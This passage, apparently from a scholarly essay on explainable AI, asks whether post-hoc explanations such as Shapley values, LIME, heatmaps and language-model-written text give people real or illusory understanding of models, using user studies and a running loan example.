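Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) provided the kind of evidence Trout lacked. They tested whether people overrate their understanding of how things work, a tendency they called the illusion of explanatory depth. Ylikoski and *Understanding, fast and shallow* both describe the procedure.

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
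2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items, then rated again how well they had understood them at the start.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and gave another rating.
5. They read an expert's explanation and rated their initial understanding once more.

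Ylikoski reports that the ratings fell sharply across several studies and that participants were often shocked by their own ignorance. The effect was much weaker for facts such as capital cities, for film plots and for procedures such as cooking pasta. General overconfidence would not explain that difference, so doubts about research on general overconfidence are not enough to dismiss this result.

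Keil suggested several reasons why people overestimate their understanding. They may mistake what they can see in an object for what they know about it. They may know what a part does, such as that brakes stop a car, and assume they also know how it works. It is also hard to tell when an explanation is complete, and people seldom have to give one, so they get little practice at finding gaps in their knowledge. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* similarly proposes that people answer the easier question of how to operate a device instead of the harder question of how it works. A loan applicant who knows that a credit score predicts default could likewise assume they know how the lender calculates the score.

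In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers and colleagues (2023) found that trying to explain a zipper also made people say they knew less about how snow forms. The experiment is usually taken to show that people discover gaps in their knowledge of zippers by trying to explain them, but some of the fall in ratings may be a general loss of confidence. To show that a particular rating was too high, researchers need to compare it with what the person can do.

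An incomplete explanation does not by itself create an illusion of understanding either. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, argues that scientific explanations are always incomplete and recommends treating them as provisional. For example, a borrower who knows that a feature score leaves out interactions between features does not mistake it for a complete explanation.

Rozenblit and Keil asked about knowledge that people already had, whereas someone who gets a post-hoc explanation has only just received it. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) studied newly received explanations in nine experiments with 6,698 participants. One explanation of why some candy gives off light when crushed was circular: "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light." Another version added jargon about colliding "charged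 leptons" and electromagnetic waves. On average, adding jargon made circular explanations 0.68 points more satisfying but did not make complete ones more satisfying. Invented words such as "dryholysis" also made circular explanations more satisfying.

Cruz and Lombrozo conclude that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation but assume that the jargon fills it. The advantage of jargon shrank when readers had to answer a follow-up question or write their own explanation. But satisfaction is not quite the same as a sense of understanding. When jargon replaced plain words, readers found the circular explanations more satisfying but less comprehensible, so they seem to have been content with explanations they knew they could not follow.

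Demanding tasks can also correct people's confidence in what they have learned. In a study of 244 physics students, *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* found that applying an explainer video's content to new situations reduced the illusion by 0.69 standard deviations, compared with only watching the video. Researchers have since measured similar illusions in people given explanations of AI systems.

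### Understanding as a set of abilities

Ylikoski treats understanding as an ability that rests on knowledge of what depends on what. People can demonstrate it by controlling a thing, predicting its behaviour or explaining it. Explaining largely means answering questions about what would happen if something were different. Understanding comes in degrees on this view, because a person can answer more or fewer such questions.

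The philosopher Alison Hills (2016) gives a more detailed list for understanding why something is so. On Hills's account, someone who understands why the postcode lender's model denied an applicant can:

- follow another person's explanation that the postcode was the reason;
- give that explanation in their own words;
- conclude from a flagged postcode that the model will deny the application;
- conclude from an unflagged postcode that it will approve the application;
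- identify the flagged postcode as the reason, given the denial;
- identify the unflagged postcode as the reason, given an approval.

A borrower can quickly learn to follow and repeat an explanation by reading it in a letter. Dealing with a different application takes more than that, and a plausible letter may not help with it at all.

Timo Speith and colleagues have proposed a similar list of abilities for explainable AI. *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) summarises them as recognising, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing. Different people need different abilities. An applicant may want to assess whether a decision was fair, while a developer needs to design a better system.

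Khalifa argues against this view that understanding is knowing a correct explanation. To understand the denial, the applicant must know that the model denied the loan, that they live in a flagged postcode, and that the postcode explains the denial. Khalifa still gives abilities a prominent role, and the two accounts agree in most cases because a person who knows the right explanation can usually use it.

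### One output or the whole model

Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, distinguishes understanding why a model made one decision from understanding the model as a system of connected parts. An applicant could understand why they were denied without knowing which other postcodes are on the list.

Páez argues that understanding a decision requires some understanding of the model. His example is a person who has often heard that greenhouse gases cause global warming, but has no idea what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped. Páez says this person knows why the Earth is warming but does not understand why. Likewise, an applicant does not understand a denial if they can repeat "it was my postcode" but cannot say whether a pay rise would help.

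Páez also claims that changing a model's inputs and watching its outputs is not genuine counterfactual reasoning, because it involves generalising from a few trials without knowing how the model works. This is too strict for the postcode lender, where applicants could learn from reruns whether income mattered. But Páez is right that reruns have limits, since two models can give the same output for every application and still work differently.

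### A definition of warranted understanding

Suppose two applicants correctly believe that their postcode was the reason for a denial. One reran the application with other postcodes, and the other believed a letter. They may feel equally sure and give the same answers to every question, but only one of them has checked. The following definition captures the difference:

A person's belief that they understand a model is warranted if it rests on evidence that would have been different, and would have left them less confident, if the explanation had been false.

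The explanation could have been false, either because the lender gave a different reason or because the model worked differently. An applicant who reran the application would then have seen results that conflicted with the letter, but one who only read the letter would have been just as confident in it.

Under this definition, someone who is confident in a false explanation cannot have a warranted belief based on it, however carefully they checked it, because their confidence is high even though the explanation is false. This may seem odd, since in everyday speech we might call such a person justified but unlucky. Robert Nozick proposed a similar condition for knowledge in 1981, and many philosophers rejected it as too demanding. The condition is easier to defend here, where the question is how well people's confidence indicates that an explanation is right.

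Confidence in an explanation can be more or less warranted, depending on the quality of the check. A check that would expose nine in ten false explanations gives more warrant than one that would expose two in ten. People don't have to do the checking themselves. A borrower's confidence can be warranted if it depends on an independent auditor who tests the lender's explanations and would have reported a false one.

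Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022), in *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, came close to testing this condition directly. They randomly assigned 149 trainee primary teachers to watch one of two short videos about force. Both had the same narrator and visuals, but one taught the common misconception that a moving object has force stored in it.

| | False video | Correct video |
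|---|---|---|
| Belief of understanding (1 is strongest, 5 weakest) | 1.66 | 1.71 |
| Score for correct ideas, before and after | 0.48, 0.50 | 0.45, 0.63 |
| Score for misconceptions, before and after | 0.34, 0.65 | 0.33, 0.35 |

Students who watched the false video learned the misconception and were about as sure as the others that they had understood. Those who watched the correct video therefore had little basis for their confidence, even though they had learned something true. However, the students knew little physics, and getting the videos through their university may have made them more trusting. A physicist would presumably have been less confident after the false video.

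### Four users

Four invented people deal with the postcode lender. Amy gets a letter saying her income was too low, and she believes it. Ben, a clerk, has processed the lender's applications for years. Carla has compared 1,000 past decisions with applicants' incomes and concluded that the model rejects applicants with low incomes. Dev gets a letter that correctly gives his postcode as the reason, but he would have believed any other.

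| | Feels that they understand | Predicts ordinary decisions | Knows the effect of a new income or postcode | Warranted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | Yes | Not tested | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | Yes | No belief to assess |
| Carla | Yes | Yes, 95% | No | No |
| Dev | Yes | Yes, if he knows the flagged postcodes | Yes | No |

Critics of post-hoc explanation have in mind someone like Amy, who wrongly thinks that a better-paid job would get her the loan.

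Ben resembles the listeners who learned voices without noticing. He can say what the model will do with a changed application, but he cannot put the reason into words and does not think he understands it. Ylikoski would say that Ben can predict the model but lacks the explicit understanding that science requires. If someone showed Ben his record of correct predictions, he could justifiably come to believe that he can predict the model.

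Philosophers would disagree about whether Carla understands the model. For de Regt (2015), understanding is the skill of using a theory to predict how a system behaves, and the theory must be intelligible but need not be true. Carla's rule is easy to use and usually right, so she seems to have some understanding on this view. Khalifa would say she has no understanding of why the model denies people, because income is not the correct explanation. A defender of de Regt could also deny that she understands, because she would wrongly predict how the model responds to a changed income, which is part of its behaviour.

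Páez discusses an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard in which a man blames vandals for a house fire that faulty wiring caused. The man plainly does not understand the fire. Páez also discusses an engineer who explains a bridge collapse with Newtonian physics, which is strictly false, but who surely understands something. Carla is closer to the man, because her rule gives the wrong answer about a pay rise, while Newtonian physics gives nearly correct answers about what would have happened to a stronger bridge. Whether the simplified models behind explanations are more like Newton's theory is a larger dispute. Carla does have one warranted belief, that her rule matches 95% of these decisions, because a worse rule would have matched fewer of them.

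Dev's case is harder. He has all the abilities on Hills's list, and an ability account gives no obvious reason why it should matter how he got them. Jonathan Kvanvig has argued that understanding can survive this kind of luck. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge*, holds that understanding is a kind of knowledge and that luck can undermine it in the same way. Pritchard takes a position between them, on which whether Dev understands his denial depends on the lender. He does not understand it if the lender picks reasons at random and happened to pick the right one, but he may if the lender reports its reasons honestly, even if most other lenders do not report theirs honestly.

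Dev may or may not understand, but under the definition of warranted understanding, his confidence is no evidence that he does. If the lender replaces its model and starts sending false reasons, he will believe those too.

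## Experiments on people who are shown explanations

Two steps of the argument against post-hoc explanations are claims about people, so experiments can test them. Step 1 is that people judge an explanation by its plausibility, because they usually cannot check it against the model. Step 5 is that accepting an explanation gives people a sense of understanding. Dev, who would have believed any letter from his lender, illustrates both steps, but he is invented, so he is not evidence for them. Researchers have shown volunteers accurate, inaccurate and empty explanations and asked how well they understood the model. The more useful studies also tested the volunteers' actual understanding.

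### Self-ratings before and after a test

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) adapted Rozenblit and Keil's procedure to Shapley values. Participants played private lenders on a website where individuals ask for loans, and a model predicted each borrower's risk of default. The model was a random forest of 100 decision trees, which decides by majority vote, and it used seven features, including credit history and number of dependants. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, with red cells for features that raised the predicted risk and blue cells for features that lowered it. They could also load more requests, or invent a borrower and see the model's prediction.

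Forty people took part in the study on a video call with a moderator, and 107 crowd workers, all with degrees, did it alone. The crowd workers first saw a table of predictions without explanations. Everyone then explored the Shapley values, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and saw their results. After each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

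| What participants had just done | Moderated group | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Explored predictions without explanations | (skipped) | 4.33 |
| Explored the Shapley values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Written their own explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answered the test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seen their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The moderated group got an average of 2.85 of the eight questions right and the crowd workers 2.66. Guessing would have given 1.86.

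Both groups became less confident, but at different points. In the moderated group, ratings fell as soon as people tried to write an explanation, as they had for Rozenblit and Keil's participants. The crowd workers' ratings hardly changed when they wrote an explanation or took the test, and fell only when they saw their scores. They had also spent less time exploring the Shapley values, an average of 3.8 minutes compared with 9.8 in the moderated group. Chromik and colleagues conclude that explaining something to oneself corrects overconfidence only in people who are willing to put in the effort. A borrower who reads a refusal letter at home is probably more like the crowd workers, but does not receive a test score.

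Six members of the moderated group thought aloud as they worked. All six noticed that the features interacted, but they often misjudged how much. Some remembered a rule, for example that self-employed people in rural areas were a high risk, but overlooked another feature that also mattered. Some assumed that a feature must always raise the risk or always lower it, and called the model illogical when a feature did both.

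The study is weaker evidence against Shapley explanations than the fall in ratings suggests. The crowd workers rated themselves 4.33 before seeing any explanation, so the Shapley values raised their confidence by at most 0.42 of a point. Some of that increase may have come from the extra time with the table, since no comparison group spent that time without explanations. The crowd workers also took no test before they saw the Shapley values, so it is unknown whether the explanations improved their predictions.

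The ratings and the test also measured different things. Chromik and colleagues told participants that a 4 meant understanding the relative importance of the features, and that a 7 meant understanding the effect of particular values and any interactions. Someone could honestly choose 4 or 5 and still do badly on the test, where six of the questions required choosing which of five bands a borrower's risk fell into. If the model predicted 11%, the answers "21–40%" and "81–100%" were scored as equally wrong. The crowd workers' answers were on average 1.22 bands from the correct one, compared with 1.7 for guessing, so they had learned something about the model. Part of the final drop in their ratings may have been disappointment with a low score on a hard test.

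### Heatmaps of known accuracy

All of Chromik's participants saw genuine Shapley values, so the study cannot show whether wrong explanations would have felt any different. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled how accurate the explanations were. They generated jagged lines of 200 points and added a peak or a valley, 30 points wide, at a random place in each. A simulated AI put lines with an added peak in class A and those with an added valley in class B. The lines had many other peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed help to find the added one. A heatmap laid over the line supposedly marked the part the AI had used. For one group, the heatmap was centred on the added peak or valley. For the other three, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the right place.

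Two hundred people with degrees took part, each at one level of accuracy. They predicted the AI's decision on 20 lines and learned after each one whether they were right, then predicted 20 more without feedback. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Overlap of heatmap with the right place | Average accuracy on the last 20 lines | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
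| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so people shown the two worst heatmaps had learned almost nothing that helped them predict. Even so, 40% of those at an overlap of 70% and 37% of those at 55% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of the group shown fully accurate heatmaps. People with the two worst heatmaps had received feedback on 20 predictions, which should have warned them that they didn't understand. A few may have been misled by lucky guesses, since about one in four people guessing at random would get at least 12 out of 20 right.

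These figures let us roughly estimate how strongly a feeling of understanding indicates an accurate explanation, which is the subject of step 6. If a person is equally likely to receive a fully accurate heatmap or one with an overlap of 55%, and afterwards says that they understand the AI, the probability that they had the accurate heatmap is 59 / (59 + 37), or 61%. This is only slightly higher than the initial 50%. The feeling may be even weaker evidence for a borrower, who gets no feedback at all.

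People's ratings of the explanations were also a poor guide to how well they could predict. In the group with fully accurate heatmaps, five ratings, including the one about understanding, had correlations of 0.28 to 0.43 with prediction accuracy. In the other groups, the correlations were mostly close to zero. A user would therefore need to know that an explanation was right before relying on such ratings.

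Accurate heatmaps did not help everyone. In the 100% group, 23 of the 51 people predicted at least 80% of the decisions correctly, while many of the rest did little better than chance. Only 12 of those 23 named the right pattern. Nine described a different one and two reported none. The other 11 may resemble Ben, the clerk who can predict the lender's decisions but cannot say why, or they may have struggled to describe an abstract shape in words.

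The experiment used no trained model and no real explanation method. The heatmaps were wrong in only one way, whereas a real method might scatter its errors or favour one kind of feature. Every group had a heatmap, so it is unclear whether the bad ones misled people or just didn't help them. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, and Baer and colleagues can say only that there may be a threshold between 100% and 70%.

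The experiment also provides little evidence about step 1. Nobody has an opinion about which bump in a meaningless line should matter, so there was no plausible wrong answer to mislead people. They might be even less likely to notice a plausible wrong answer such as "Your income was too low."

### Refused loan applicants

John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, came closer to the borrower's situation. He asked 400 French adults to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of 1,500 euros over 26 months, and randomly assigned them to four groups of 100. One group got no explanation. Another saw how much each of six features had mattered, according to Shapley values. A third saw counterfactuals, which here showed how far the amount or duration would have to change for the bank to approve the loan. The fourth saw the points system of a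 simpler model that also refused the application.

Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with statements about what they understood, and then answered two test questions on each kind of understanding.

| | No explanation | Shapley values | Counterfactuals | Points system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I understand the algorithm" | 4.06 | 4.45 | 3.98 | 4.90 |
| Test: what counted for or against me (out of 2) | 1.06 | 1.52 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
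| "I know how to change my application" | 3.97 | 4.46 | 4.86 | 4.84 |
| Test: which change would help (out of 2) | 0.49 | 0.55 | 1.05 | 1.36 |
| "I can predict other applications" | 3.93 | 4.31 | 4.36 | 5.02 |
| Test: effect of different facts about me (out of 2) | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 1.22 |

People who were shown Shapley values became better at saying which features had counted for or against them, though the rise in their general rating of understanding was not quite statistically significant. They also felt more able to change their application and to predict other decisions, but when tested on these tasks they did no better than people who had seen no explanation. The applicant who reads "history: 20 points" and works out what a longer credit history would do makes the same kind of mistake.

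Counterfactuals helped people change the application, as they are meant to. People who saw them also felt better able to predict other decisions, but predicted them less accurately than people who saw no explanation. John-Mathews suggests that the counterfactuals drew attention to the amount and duration of the loan and away from everything else.

The test asked two questions on each topic, all about a single refused application, so the scores depend heavily on the choice of questions. One right answer was that asking for 3,500 euros would improve the applicant's chances, which few people would expect. The points system also belonged to a different model, so differences between its column and the others may reflect the model as well as the explanation. Still, the results make the charge of false understanding more precise. People who saw Shapley values understood part of the decision, but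 they wrongly thought the explanation also covered questions it did not address.

In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) surveyed 97 papers with user studies and found that explanations usually raised people's perceived understanding but had mixed effects on their tested understanding. The survey lists results for and against without weighing them by size or quality. In one of the included studies, by contrast, showing people the workings of a model improved their test results but did not significantly change how well they thought they understood it.

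### Whether people check what they are told

Evidence on step 1 comes partly from tests of explanations that have no content. Social psychologists had found that people are more likely to agree to a request if it comes with a justification, even an empty one. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) looked for the same effect in a program that recommends food. They gave 30 people no explanation, a real one or an empty "placebic" one. They found that the placebic explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones, but with so few people, the study could easily have missed a difference.

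*My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) used made-up explanations. Eighty people guessed whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had come first or last. They then saw predictions supposedly made by an AI that had learned from the artists' names, countries and lyrics. No such AI existed, and the researchers had arranged for half of the predictions to be wrong. Half of the participants also saw explanations by ChatGPT, which the researchers had told to justify each prediction with a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

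Some of these explanations praised the singer's delivery or the upbeat tempo, which a system given only the lyrics could not have detected. Participants could have noticed this without access to a model, but nobody mentioned it. Of the 23 people who commented on plausibility, 16 found the explanations at least somewhat plausible and two found them implausible. Five of the 16 doubted that the AI had enough information, and one noticed that the explanations contradicted each other.

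However, plausible explanations did not make people follow the AI. Participants kept their own answers in more than 90% of the cases where it disagreed with them, with or without explanations. Spillner and colleagues write that those who saw explanations were slightly less likely to follow its suggestions, because seven of them switched at least once, compared with ten in the other group. But that difference is not statistically significant, and the average rate of switching was 8% in both groups. The people with explanations also reported slightly more trust, though only 31 people filled in the questionnaire, so the study does not show that bogus explanations made people more wary of the AI. It does show that people can find an explanation plausible and still keep their own answer, at least when they have heard a clip of the song and already made up their minds.

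Implausible explanations can do harm too. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), people used an image classifier whose explanations either made sense to a human or did not. When the explanations made no sense, people underestimated the classifier's accuracy, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. This is good evidence for step 1, because people were judging the system by how sensible its explanations looked. This reaction is sometimes useful, since anyone who saw LIME highlight "Posting" and "Host" would have been right to doubt the newsgroup classifier.

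Technical training only partly protects people from being misled by explanations. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) studied scientists and practitioners with machine-learning experience. In a trial run, participants interpreted features such as "crime rate" using their own ideas about housing rather than what the explanation showed, and the researchers had to rename the features F1 to F5 to stop this. Chromik and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues, in which data scientists and machine-learning engineers took visual explanations at face value and failed to use them effectively to find faults in the data or the model. They cite another study, on fraud detection, in which users did not question the explanations even when the researchers provoked them to.

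People often fail to check an explanation even when they could. Kaur's participants were professionals whose job includes finding faults in models, and the Eurovision fans only needed to compare the explanation with a description of the AI.

### Explanations in fluent prose

Most of these experiments used charts or coloured tables, which many people find hard to read, but developers can now have a language model turn them into prose. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested this with 128 people and seven visual explanations, including a LIME chart, a SHAP plot and a heatmap of a faulty circuit board. Each person saw all seven with and without a text by GPT-5.6 Sol. On a five-point scale, the text raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 and trust in the predictions from 3.76 to 4.01. Perceived understanding rose most among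 people who seldom used explanation tools. Nearly all the increase in trust was statistically associated with the increase in perceived understanding.

The study did not test what participants had understood. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the text may have helped people understand the chart or may have given them an illusion of understanding, and that their results fit both accounts equally well. Each text had six parts, but people spent only about 5% longer on pages with the text, a difference that could be due to chance. They may have skimmed it, or it may have saved them time working out what the chart showed.

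The researchers' prompt also asked the language model to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. The circuit board case had the largest gain in perceived understanding, and its text reported that heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That improvement may be a good reason to use heatmaps, but it doesn't explain how the model works.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports behavioural results from an earlier experiment. Its 306 participants judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Some saw only the advice, while others could also explore explanations on a dashboard or through a chatbot, one version of which ran on GPT-4.

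| | Advice only | Dashboard | GPT-4 chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 63% |

People who saw explanations followed the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, so their accuracy did not improve significantly. The Eurovision fans had hardly followed their AI. They could rely on their own taste, whereas few people can sense which strangers will repay a loan.

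He and colleagues suggest that an illusion of explanatory depth caused the over-reliance, but they did not test this directly, for example by asking people to rate their understanding again after a test. They also report that the GPT-4 group had a significantly worse objective understanding of the features than the other groups that saw explanations. They measured this by asking people which three features had most influenced their own decision and comparing the answers with SHAP's ranking for the model, so someone who understood the model perfectly but disagreed with it would have scored badly.

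A language model can also argue for an answer without interpreting any chart. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that a language model's arguments for or against a possible answer changed how plausible people thought that answer was. The study first had annotators compare arguments from four models in a small contest, and they chose GPT-4o's as the most convincing. That is step 3 of the argument on a small scale, although the study was about persuasion, and participants judged the answer rather than the model's reasons for giving it.

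*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) examines understanding more directly by asking participants to predict how a language model would answer a follow-up question and to write down their reasoning. The model's self-explanation could help if it stated a criterion that the model also applied to the follow-up. It was less useful if the follow-up changed one important condition and the explanation focused on something else. Persuasive explanations that gave no real clue to the next answer could lead participants to abandon a correct prediction for a wrong one. The evidence consists of selected cases, which show that this happens but not how often.

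### When explanations improve prediction

Explanations sometimes help people predict a model's decisions, which matters for step 5. In the main part of their study, Jalali and colleagues showed 46 technically trained people LIME or SHAP explanations of a network that sorted Boston homes into three price classes. With both methods, participants predicted the network's decisions better when they also saw explanations of cases it had misclassified and of counterfactual cases. The same people did the tasks with and without the extra cases, so practice may account for some of the gain. SHAP explanations were also harder to interpret for homes near the boundary between two classes, and a borrower just short of approval would be similarly close to a boundary.

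Rong and colleagues list other successes. In one study, heatmaps helped people understand an image classifier, and in another, feature scores and counterfactuals raised people's scores on tests of understanding. But a study that compared several methods on text and tables found a benefit only for LIME on tables. In another experiment, people who could see how a model worked were less able to spot its mistakes.

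In the successes, as in the husky experiment and John-Mathews's counterfactuals, the explanation supplied the kind of information that the task required. People shown a patch of snow can tell that a classifier relies on snow, and an applicant given a threshold knows how far to change the loan.

### How far the two steps hold

Step 1 holds up well, but it should add that people often do not check explanations even when they could. The evidence is strongest for people without technical training. The evidence for specialists comes from a few small studies, but these agree with the earlier finding that researchers and engineers often choose between conflicting explanations by intuition or by the reputation of the method. Nourani also found that people use plausibility to judge the whole system, not only the explanation.

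Step 5 holds as a tendency, but the effect is modest. Shapley values raised self-rated understanding by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale in both Chromik's and John-Mathews's studies, and generated text raised it by 0.35 on a five-point scale. People are already fairly confident before they see an explanation, and not every explanation had an effect. Counterfactuals, for example, did not make John-Mathews's participants more inclined to say they understood the algorithm. The critics have a stronger case that people's sense of understanding does not match their ability. When the heatmaps were poor, Baer's participants lost nearly all their ability to predict the AI, but more than a third still said they understood it. This is the most direct support for step 6, though it comes from a single experiment with artificial data.

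Nobody in the loan experiments had applied for a loan. Real applicants have more reason to study an explanation carefully, and they may also be more eager to believe one that tells them what to do next. Either could change the gap between what people feel they understand and what they can show they understand.

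## The defence that explanations are simplified models

People can misjudge how well they understand a model and still have learned something about it. John-Mathews's participants overrated what Shapley values had taught them, but they got better at saying which features had counted for or against them. The strongest conclusion that critics draw from Lipton's warning is that post-hoc explanations cannot give understanding at all. That conclusion rules out even this partial learning, and it depends on a premise about how closely an explanation has to match its model.

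### The rationalization objection

In 2021, Boris Babic and three colleagues wrote in *Science* that explanations of opaque medical systems are "fool's gold". A second model, built after the fact, produces these explanations, so the reasons they give need not be the reasons behind the prediction. This is the rationalization objection to post-hoc explanations. Babic and his colleagues argued that users gain only "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the system better.

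The best-known form of the objection is Rudin's (2018) claim, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, that "explanations must be wrong." An explanation that matched everything the model computes would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. Any explanation simpler than the model must therefore differ from it somewhere. Rudin adds that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. Users who cannot tell which cases are wrong cannot trust the explanation, and so cannot trust the model either.

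The first part of this argument works against a stand-in meant to replace the model for every input, but it does not show that every statement about a model is false. The postcode lender could tell an applicant that the model denied the loan because the applicant's postcode was on its list. That statement would be true without being a copy of the model, since it omits the list itself and nearly everything the model computes.

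The 90% figure is also a poor guide to how many explanations are right. The income rule matched 95% of the postcode lender's decisions and gave the wrong reason every time. Rudin makes a similar point about COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether defendants will be arrested again. ProPublica journalists built a linear model of its scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. According to Rudin, COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. She suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. This would help borrowers, because "the model usually refuses people with low incomes" is true of the postcode lender, but "the model refused you because of your low income" is false.

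An explanation can still omit so much that it becomes useless. Rudin shows two heatmaps of one photograph, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", that look essentially the same. They show which part of the picture was relevant to the network's output, but not why that part suggested a dog or a flute.

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, develop the objection for lawyers. They call methods such as LIME "insincere-by-design" and compare them to a clerk who has to tell a prisoner why a judge refused parole. The clerk looks through that morning's decisions, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma, and cites the prisoner's lack of one. The judge may have had a different reason. If everyone who got parole had also worn a blue T-shirt, the clerk could have cited that with equal support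 from the data. Lawyers who believed the clerk might waste time challenging the judge's reliance on diplomas.

Their other main example is an imaginary law school where a neural network selects students by test score and grade average. A straight line approximates the network's curved boundary well for typical applicants. For someone with a test score of 175, close to the maximum, the line implies that a grade average of about 3.0 is enough, but the network requires about 3.4. Babic and Cohen acknowledge that LIME would draw a different line for that student. They count this as further evidence of insincerity, because two rejected students who compared their explanations would find that no single rule accounted for both. They liken the school to someone who turns down a date by saying "I won't date men under six feet" and a month later is dating a man who is 5′8″.

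Both comparisons are unfair to LIME. LIME reruns the model on altered inputs, whereas the clerk has only past decisions and cannot ask the judge to decide the case again with a diploma added. If T-shirt colour were an input that the model ignored, removing it would not change the output, so LIME would give it a score close to zero. The clerk is more like a stand-in fitted only to past decisions, such as the income rule.

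The person who cited height stated a general rule and then broke it, but a LIME explanation describes the model only near one input. A curved decision boundary has different slopes at different points, so two different linear explanations can both be accurate. The school would be insincere only if it presented one student's explanation as its admissions policy. Applicants may well read it that way, though, because they want to know what to do next year.

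### The reply from scientific models

The philosopher Will Fleisher answered the rationalization objection in 2022. He first restated it in a form that he thought was easier to defend.

1. A method such as LIME computes something different from the original model.
2. Its results match those of the original only imperfectly.
3. An explanation that differs from the model in both these ways probably gives no significant understanding of it.
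4. Post-hoc explanations therefore give no significant understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises and rejects the third, because the same standard would rule out much of science. Scientists often use idealizations, which are deliberate simplifications or distortions that help people understand something. A standard example is the ideal gas law,

PV = nRT

where P is a gas's pressure, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T the temperature and R a constant. The law treats molecules as if they had no effect on each other, which is false, and its predictions are accurate only under some conditions. Yet a student who learns it comes to understand something about why a sealed can may burst in a fire.

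Fleisher also discusses a model that is much further from the truth. Vampire bats feed regurgitated blood to other bats that have failed to find a meal. To understand how natural selection could favour this generosity, biologists modelled the bats as players in a repeated game, in a population that, unlike any real colony, is infinitely large and reproduces asexually. These false assumptions remove chance and the shuffling of genes, so that biologists can see how returning favours benefits a bat in the long run.

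According to Fleisher, LIME's distortions serve the same purpose as these idealizations. LIME replaces a network that nobody can follow with a short list of weighted features. It gives unimportant features a weight of zero, much as the ideal gas law sets the forces between molecules to zero. It also considers only inputs close to the original, which differ from it by the sort of small changes a borrower might be able to make. Fleisher treats these similarities as evidence, but not proof, that LIME's distortions are idealizations, since a plainly false model can be simple too. A successful model must also predict well, and its users must be able to do something with its information about causes. This last condition is close to what ability accounts of understanding require.

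The reply refutes the claim that post-hoc explanations *cannot* give understanding. The husky experiment shows that imperfect agreement and a different method of calculation do not rule out understanding. But the reply does not show that any particular explanation resembles the gas law. Fleisher accepts that successful uses may currently be rare, partly because methods so often disagree. In the abstract of a later talk, Fleisher (2023) argued that treating explanations as idealized models can also partly relieve the problem of disagreement. Knoks and Raleigh (2025) discuss the comparison further in *Skepticism about Post-hoc Explainability and Idealized Models*.

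### Sullivan's criteria

*SIDEs* (Sullivan 2024) describes an idealization that failed, in a model the Dutch health institute built in 2021 to track nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the institute assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. As a result, farmers got too much of the blame, and the institute later removed the assumption. The gas law also contains a deliberate falsehood, so something other than falsehood must distinguish a good idealization from a deceptive one.

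Sullivan proposes checking four things:

- **Purpose.** What the explanation is for, such as understanding a decision or getting a different one next time.
- **Practice.** What kind of simplification it makes, and what justifies that kind.
- **Ideals and rules.** What standard the simplification should meet, and whether it passes a test of that standard.
- **Presentation.** Whether the people who receive it know what it is for and where it stops being reliable.

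An idealization fails if it falls short on any of these, or if they do not fit together. For the second, Sullivan takes minimalist idealization as a working assumption, which permits distorting only what makes no difference to the outcome. This can be turned into a test in more than one way, and the example of the postcode lender shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose a low-income applicant from a flagged postcode receives one of two explanations.

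| Sullivan's rule | "Your income was too low" | "Your postcode is on our list" |
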